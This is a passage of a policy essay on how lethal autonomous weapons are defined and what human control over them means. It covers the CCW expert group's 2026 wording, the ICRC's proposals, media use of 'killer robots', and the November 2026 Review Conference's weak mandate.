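Weapons that nobody would call autonomous can also fail the standard if human control over them is weak. In an interview with Inverse (2016), Peter Asaro, who had questioned the use of a bomb in Dallas, said that a ban on autonomous weapons probably wouldn't cover remote-controlled tanks. He still wanted to know how much the person choosing the targets could see, and how many tanks that person was supervising. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft, for a fighter and shot it down. Wyatt uses this case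 to argue that human control also requires training and ways to verify a target.

But "meaningful" is at least as vague as "autonomous", so part of the old dispute moved to the new term. The lawyer Christof Heyns, whom Wyatt cites, thought a police weapon would still be under meaningful human control if a person had authorised the specific target and use of force, even if the weapon attacked later. Someone who thinks a person must be able to call off the attack until the last moment would disagree. According to Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'* (2026), an explainer by the news agency AFP, the United States speaks of "appropriate levels" of human judgement, while France says that a human must stay in the decision-making loop. When the experts met in September 2025, they debated the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental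 Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

Listing what control requires is one way to make the standard less vague. In comments on a draft, the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, said that a key component of control is an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects. It added that tests in realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. An army that had tested a learned system only in simulation would therefore have little basis for claiming to understand it.

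The ICRC's August 2026 *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* urged states to keep the draft's definition, because rules about control still have to apply to some set of weapons. It also urged them to keep the draft's detailed requirements for human judgement and control. The paper proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of a person or whose target profile represents people. It also proposed limiting autonomous attacks to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while they are aboard, but it could be carrying civilians again by the time an autonomous weapon strikes.

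These proposals would have had different effects in Ukraine. A ban on targeting people would have covered the test near Bakhmut, if the drones were looking for soldiers. It probably wouldn't have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone, whose software was trained to recognise propane tanks, even though the drone killed three people. The restriction to military objectives by nature would have ruled out that attack, because a propane tank at a petrol station isn't one. A Patriot battery firing automatically at ballistic missiles would comply with both rules.

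The experts did not adopt the proposed ban on targeting people. On 3 December the ICRC's law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which called on states to reconsider the ban.

### The wording the experts agreed

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, quotes the key paragraph. The experts apply the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" to any "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

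The table compares this wording with two older definitions.

| Weapon | Pentagon's directive | China's five characteristics | Experts' wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that a pilot steers until impact | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous, unless it can also select targets itself |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Probably autonomous |
| Zaporizhzhia drone | Autonomous, if Ukraine's account is right | Probably not autonomous | Autonomous, if Ukraine's account is right |

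Whether the description covers a piloted drone depends on the word "capable". An ordinary FPV drone cannot select a target, so it falls outside the description. But if its makers add software that can find and attack people, the description seems to cover it even when a pilot steers it for the whole flight. The experts' wording is about what a weapon can do, whereas an exemption in the Pentagon's directive depends partly on how users intend to operate the weapon.

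A Patriot in automatic mode can fire without its crew's intervention, so it meets most of the description. Whether it meets the "loss of life" part is less clear, because the battery's main targets in Iraq were ballistic missiles, which have nobody aboard. But a Patriot can also shoot down a crewed aircraft, so it probably fits. The description depends on what a weapon can do, so the same battery would also seem to fit in semi-automatic mode, when a crew member must order each launch.

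If the Ukrainian account is right, the Zaporizhzhia drone fits the agreed sentence better, because nobody could intervene after launch. But that sentence doesn't define how specific a "target" has to be, so a lawyer could still argue that people selected the target when they chose the petrol station.

The experts also left it unclear where a weapon ends and the network around it begins. The expert group's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), had required a "functionally integrated combination". Sari explains in EJIL: Talk! that this excluded equipment that merely helps, such as a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The chair said the new wording, "operating together", meant the same but avoided a term that delegations might understand differently. Sari doubts this, because sensors and software in a modern network can work together in many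 changing combinations. Some of these components might now count as parts of an autonomous weapon.

Decision-support systems such as Maven would still be hard to include in the description, since people approve the targets before anyone fires. SIPRI judged that an earlier draft would not cover them.

In the July draft that the ICRC assessed, the experts proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons only in certain cases, including where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. A Patriot battery could therefore be an autonomous weapon and remain lawful.

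The final report was weaker than campaigners wanted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the report did not fully reflect the talks' progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Before the text was public, AFP reported the agreement under the headline *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The article's first line described it as a text "defining" the weapons, but someone who read only the headline could have thought states had agreed on rules.

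### The slogan "killer robots"

The best argument for the phrase "killer robots" is that editors use it. "Lethal autonomous weapon systems" means little to most readers and takes up much of a headline. In November 2026 the shorter phrase helped news outlets explain a conference about the wording of a diplomatic mandate. It also makes clear that the subject is killing, which phrases like "emerging technologies" hide.

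It is harder to show that the slogan "killer robots" won support for a treaty. Many governments came to favour one while the campaign was using the phrase, but they were also watching the technology spread. Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey found that using it made almost no difference to Americans' opinions of the weapons.

The phrase "killer robots" can also give people the wrong idea of the weapons. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026), a serious article about protecting civilians, appeared with a stock picture that suggests science fiction and has the file name "killer-robots-army". *The United Nations aims to curb 'killer robots'* (Mathis, 2026), an article for The Week, had a picture of five aircraft resembling the Reaper, a drone that crews fly from the ground. That picture suggests that the talks were about ordinary military drones.

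Wyatt objects instead that the slogan's focus on killing distracts from systems that contribute to deaths without firing, such as software that helps commanders make decisions.

It also doesn't quite match what the campaign asks for. Stop Killer Robots responded to the November outcome in *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*. In the menu above that release, the campaign invites visitors to sign a petition for "a treaty banning killer robots" and describes its policy as "new international law to ensure human control over force". The two can be compatible, since a treaty could ban some weapons and regulate others. But someone who signs the petition may expect every autonomous weapon to become illegal, including a ship's missile defences.

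### How the two sides used Libya and Ukraine

Advocates used reports of real attacks to answer the objection that autonomous weapons were far off. After the UN report on Libya, Zachary Kallenborn said the campaign was not talking about science fiction. Castellanos-Jankiewicz later argued for new rules by citing two Ukrainian cases, the Bakhmut test and the Zaporizhzhia strike, which were better evidence than the Libya report.

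After the November conference, Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said that autonomous weapons technology was already in use on the battlefield, "including AI in the targeting cycle". That phrase could cover Maven, although the experts' definition probably does not. Decision-support software may well need its own rules, but its use in Iran or Gaza does not show that states are using autonomous weapons there.

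Russia and the United States were the main opponents of a binding mandate. Jurist, a legal news site, reports that Russia thought the existing laws of war already governed autonomous technology, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Either government could hold its position without disputing what had happened in Libya or the Ukrainian account of Zaporizhzhia. If Russia deliberately attacked a civilian petrol station, existing law already forbade it. Supporters of a treaty could reply that a specific rule would be easier to apply than a general one. For example, a rule limiting autonomous attacks to military objectives by nature would not require anyone to prove what the software's developers intended.

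The press sometimes understated autonomy during the conference. On 19 November, in an article with "killer robots" in its headline and piloted drones in its picture, Mathis wrote that AI-assisted drones in Ukraine and Gaza had "remained under human control". Three months earlier, The New York Times had published strong evidence that the Zaporizhzhia drone had no link to a pilot.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

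The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia held up the agenda on the first day, and that a clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted it within a year.

Sources differ on how strongly the majority supports a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, but Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument, and being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than supporting them. If all 98 are parties to the CCW, they make up just over three-quarters of its parties, but that was not enough under the consensus rule.

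By Thursday evening delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. "Consider and formulate", the verbs in the experts' 2023 mandate, had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate" and would have kept the talks much as they were. Delegates also argued over whether a protocol should mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

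On Friday a closed meeting considered a "framework protocol", though Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what that was. During the night the majority gave up one point after another. The "protocol" became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

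The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, after which states will decide whether it should be binding. This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, under which the group could prepare only elements of an instrument. But any party can still prevent the result from becoming law.

### Six headlines for one decision

News outlets and governments described the outcome in very different ways:

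- Bot Mutiny, following the Guardian, reported that the treaty talks had collapsed.
- Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, passed on a Swissinfo report.
- The Swiss foreign ministry announced a "new mandate" and welcomed "this step forward".
- CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) continued its headline with "but no firm commitment to rein them in".
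- Jurist wrote that the conference "falls short of treaty mandate" because of American and Russian opposition.
- Løvold's headline said that the two countries had blocked legal rules.

"Collapse" fairly describes what happened to the attempt to begin treaty negotiations, but it could suggest that the conference ended with no agreement. The Swiss headline is accurate but leaves out the majority's main demand. A Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference, which gave the ministry a reason to present the result favourably. CNA and Jurist conveyed the outcome best, because their headlines included what states had failed to do.

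Several accounts were less precise about the weapons. CNA and Løvold both put "AI" in their headlines, although the experts' definition does not mention AI and could cover an old missile battery with simple software. The Swissinfo report passed on by Ziegler said that nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding "ban" on fully autonomous weapons. But Løvold describes proposals for a protocol of prohibitions and restrictions that could have left some autonomous weapons legal.

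### How much confusion mattered

The dispute in November was mainly about whether new rules would be binding. Delegates fought over the words "negotiate", "protocol", "binding" and "prohibitions", none of which describes the weapons themselves. Russia and the United States had joined the consensus on a definition only eleven weeks earlier, but that was not enough to make them accept treaty negotiations.

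Russian and American interests explain the outcome better than confusion over terms does. Ukraine said Russia was already using drones that select their own targets. The United States was setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Mathis reports that American officials, with a possible war against China in mind, did not want to limit their "ability to fight". Delegates said informally that the Russian negotiators claimed to have no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. If that is true, clearer terms would not have changed Russia's answer.

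There is also little sign that newspaper stories confused the diplomats, who had spent years discussing these distinctions. Better reporting might have increased public pressure on the governments that objected, but nobody has measured this effect.

Unclear terms contributed to the earlier delay. Wyatt considers the dispute over definitions one of the main reasons that efforts to ban the weapons stalled. Eleven years after the talks began, Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still listed the definition and the meaning of human control among the key disagreements. More direct evidence is that the chair replaced "functionally integrated" with "operating together" to avoid a term that delegations might interpret differently.

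It is hard to tell whether an objection to a definition was sincere or an excuse, because a government that wants to delay a treaty can ask the same reasonable question as one that wants to write a good treaty. But the 42 states that were ready to negotiate in September 2025 were willing to start without a final definition and settle the remaining problems during negotiations, as states often do with treaties.

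In 2027, delegates could argue for months over the experts' wording, including whether "capable" covers a piloted drone with unused targeting software and whether a petrol station counts as the "target" when software picks the tank.
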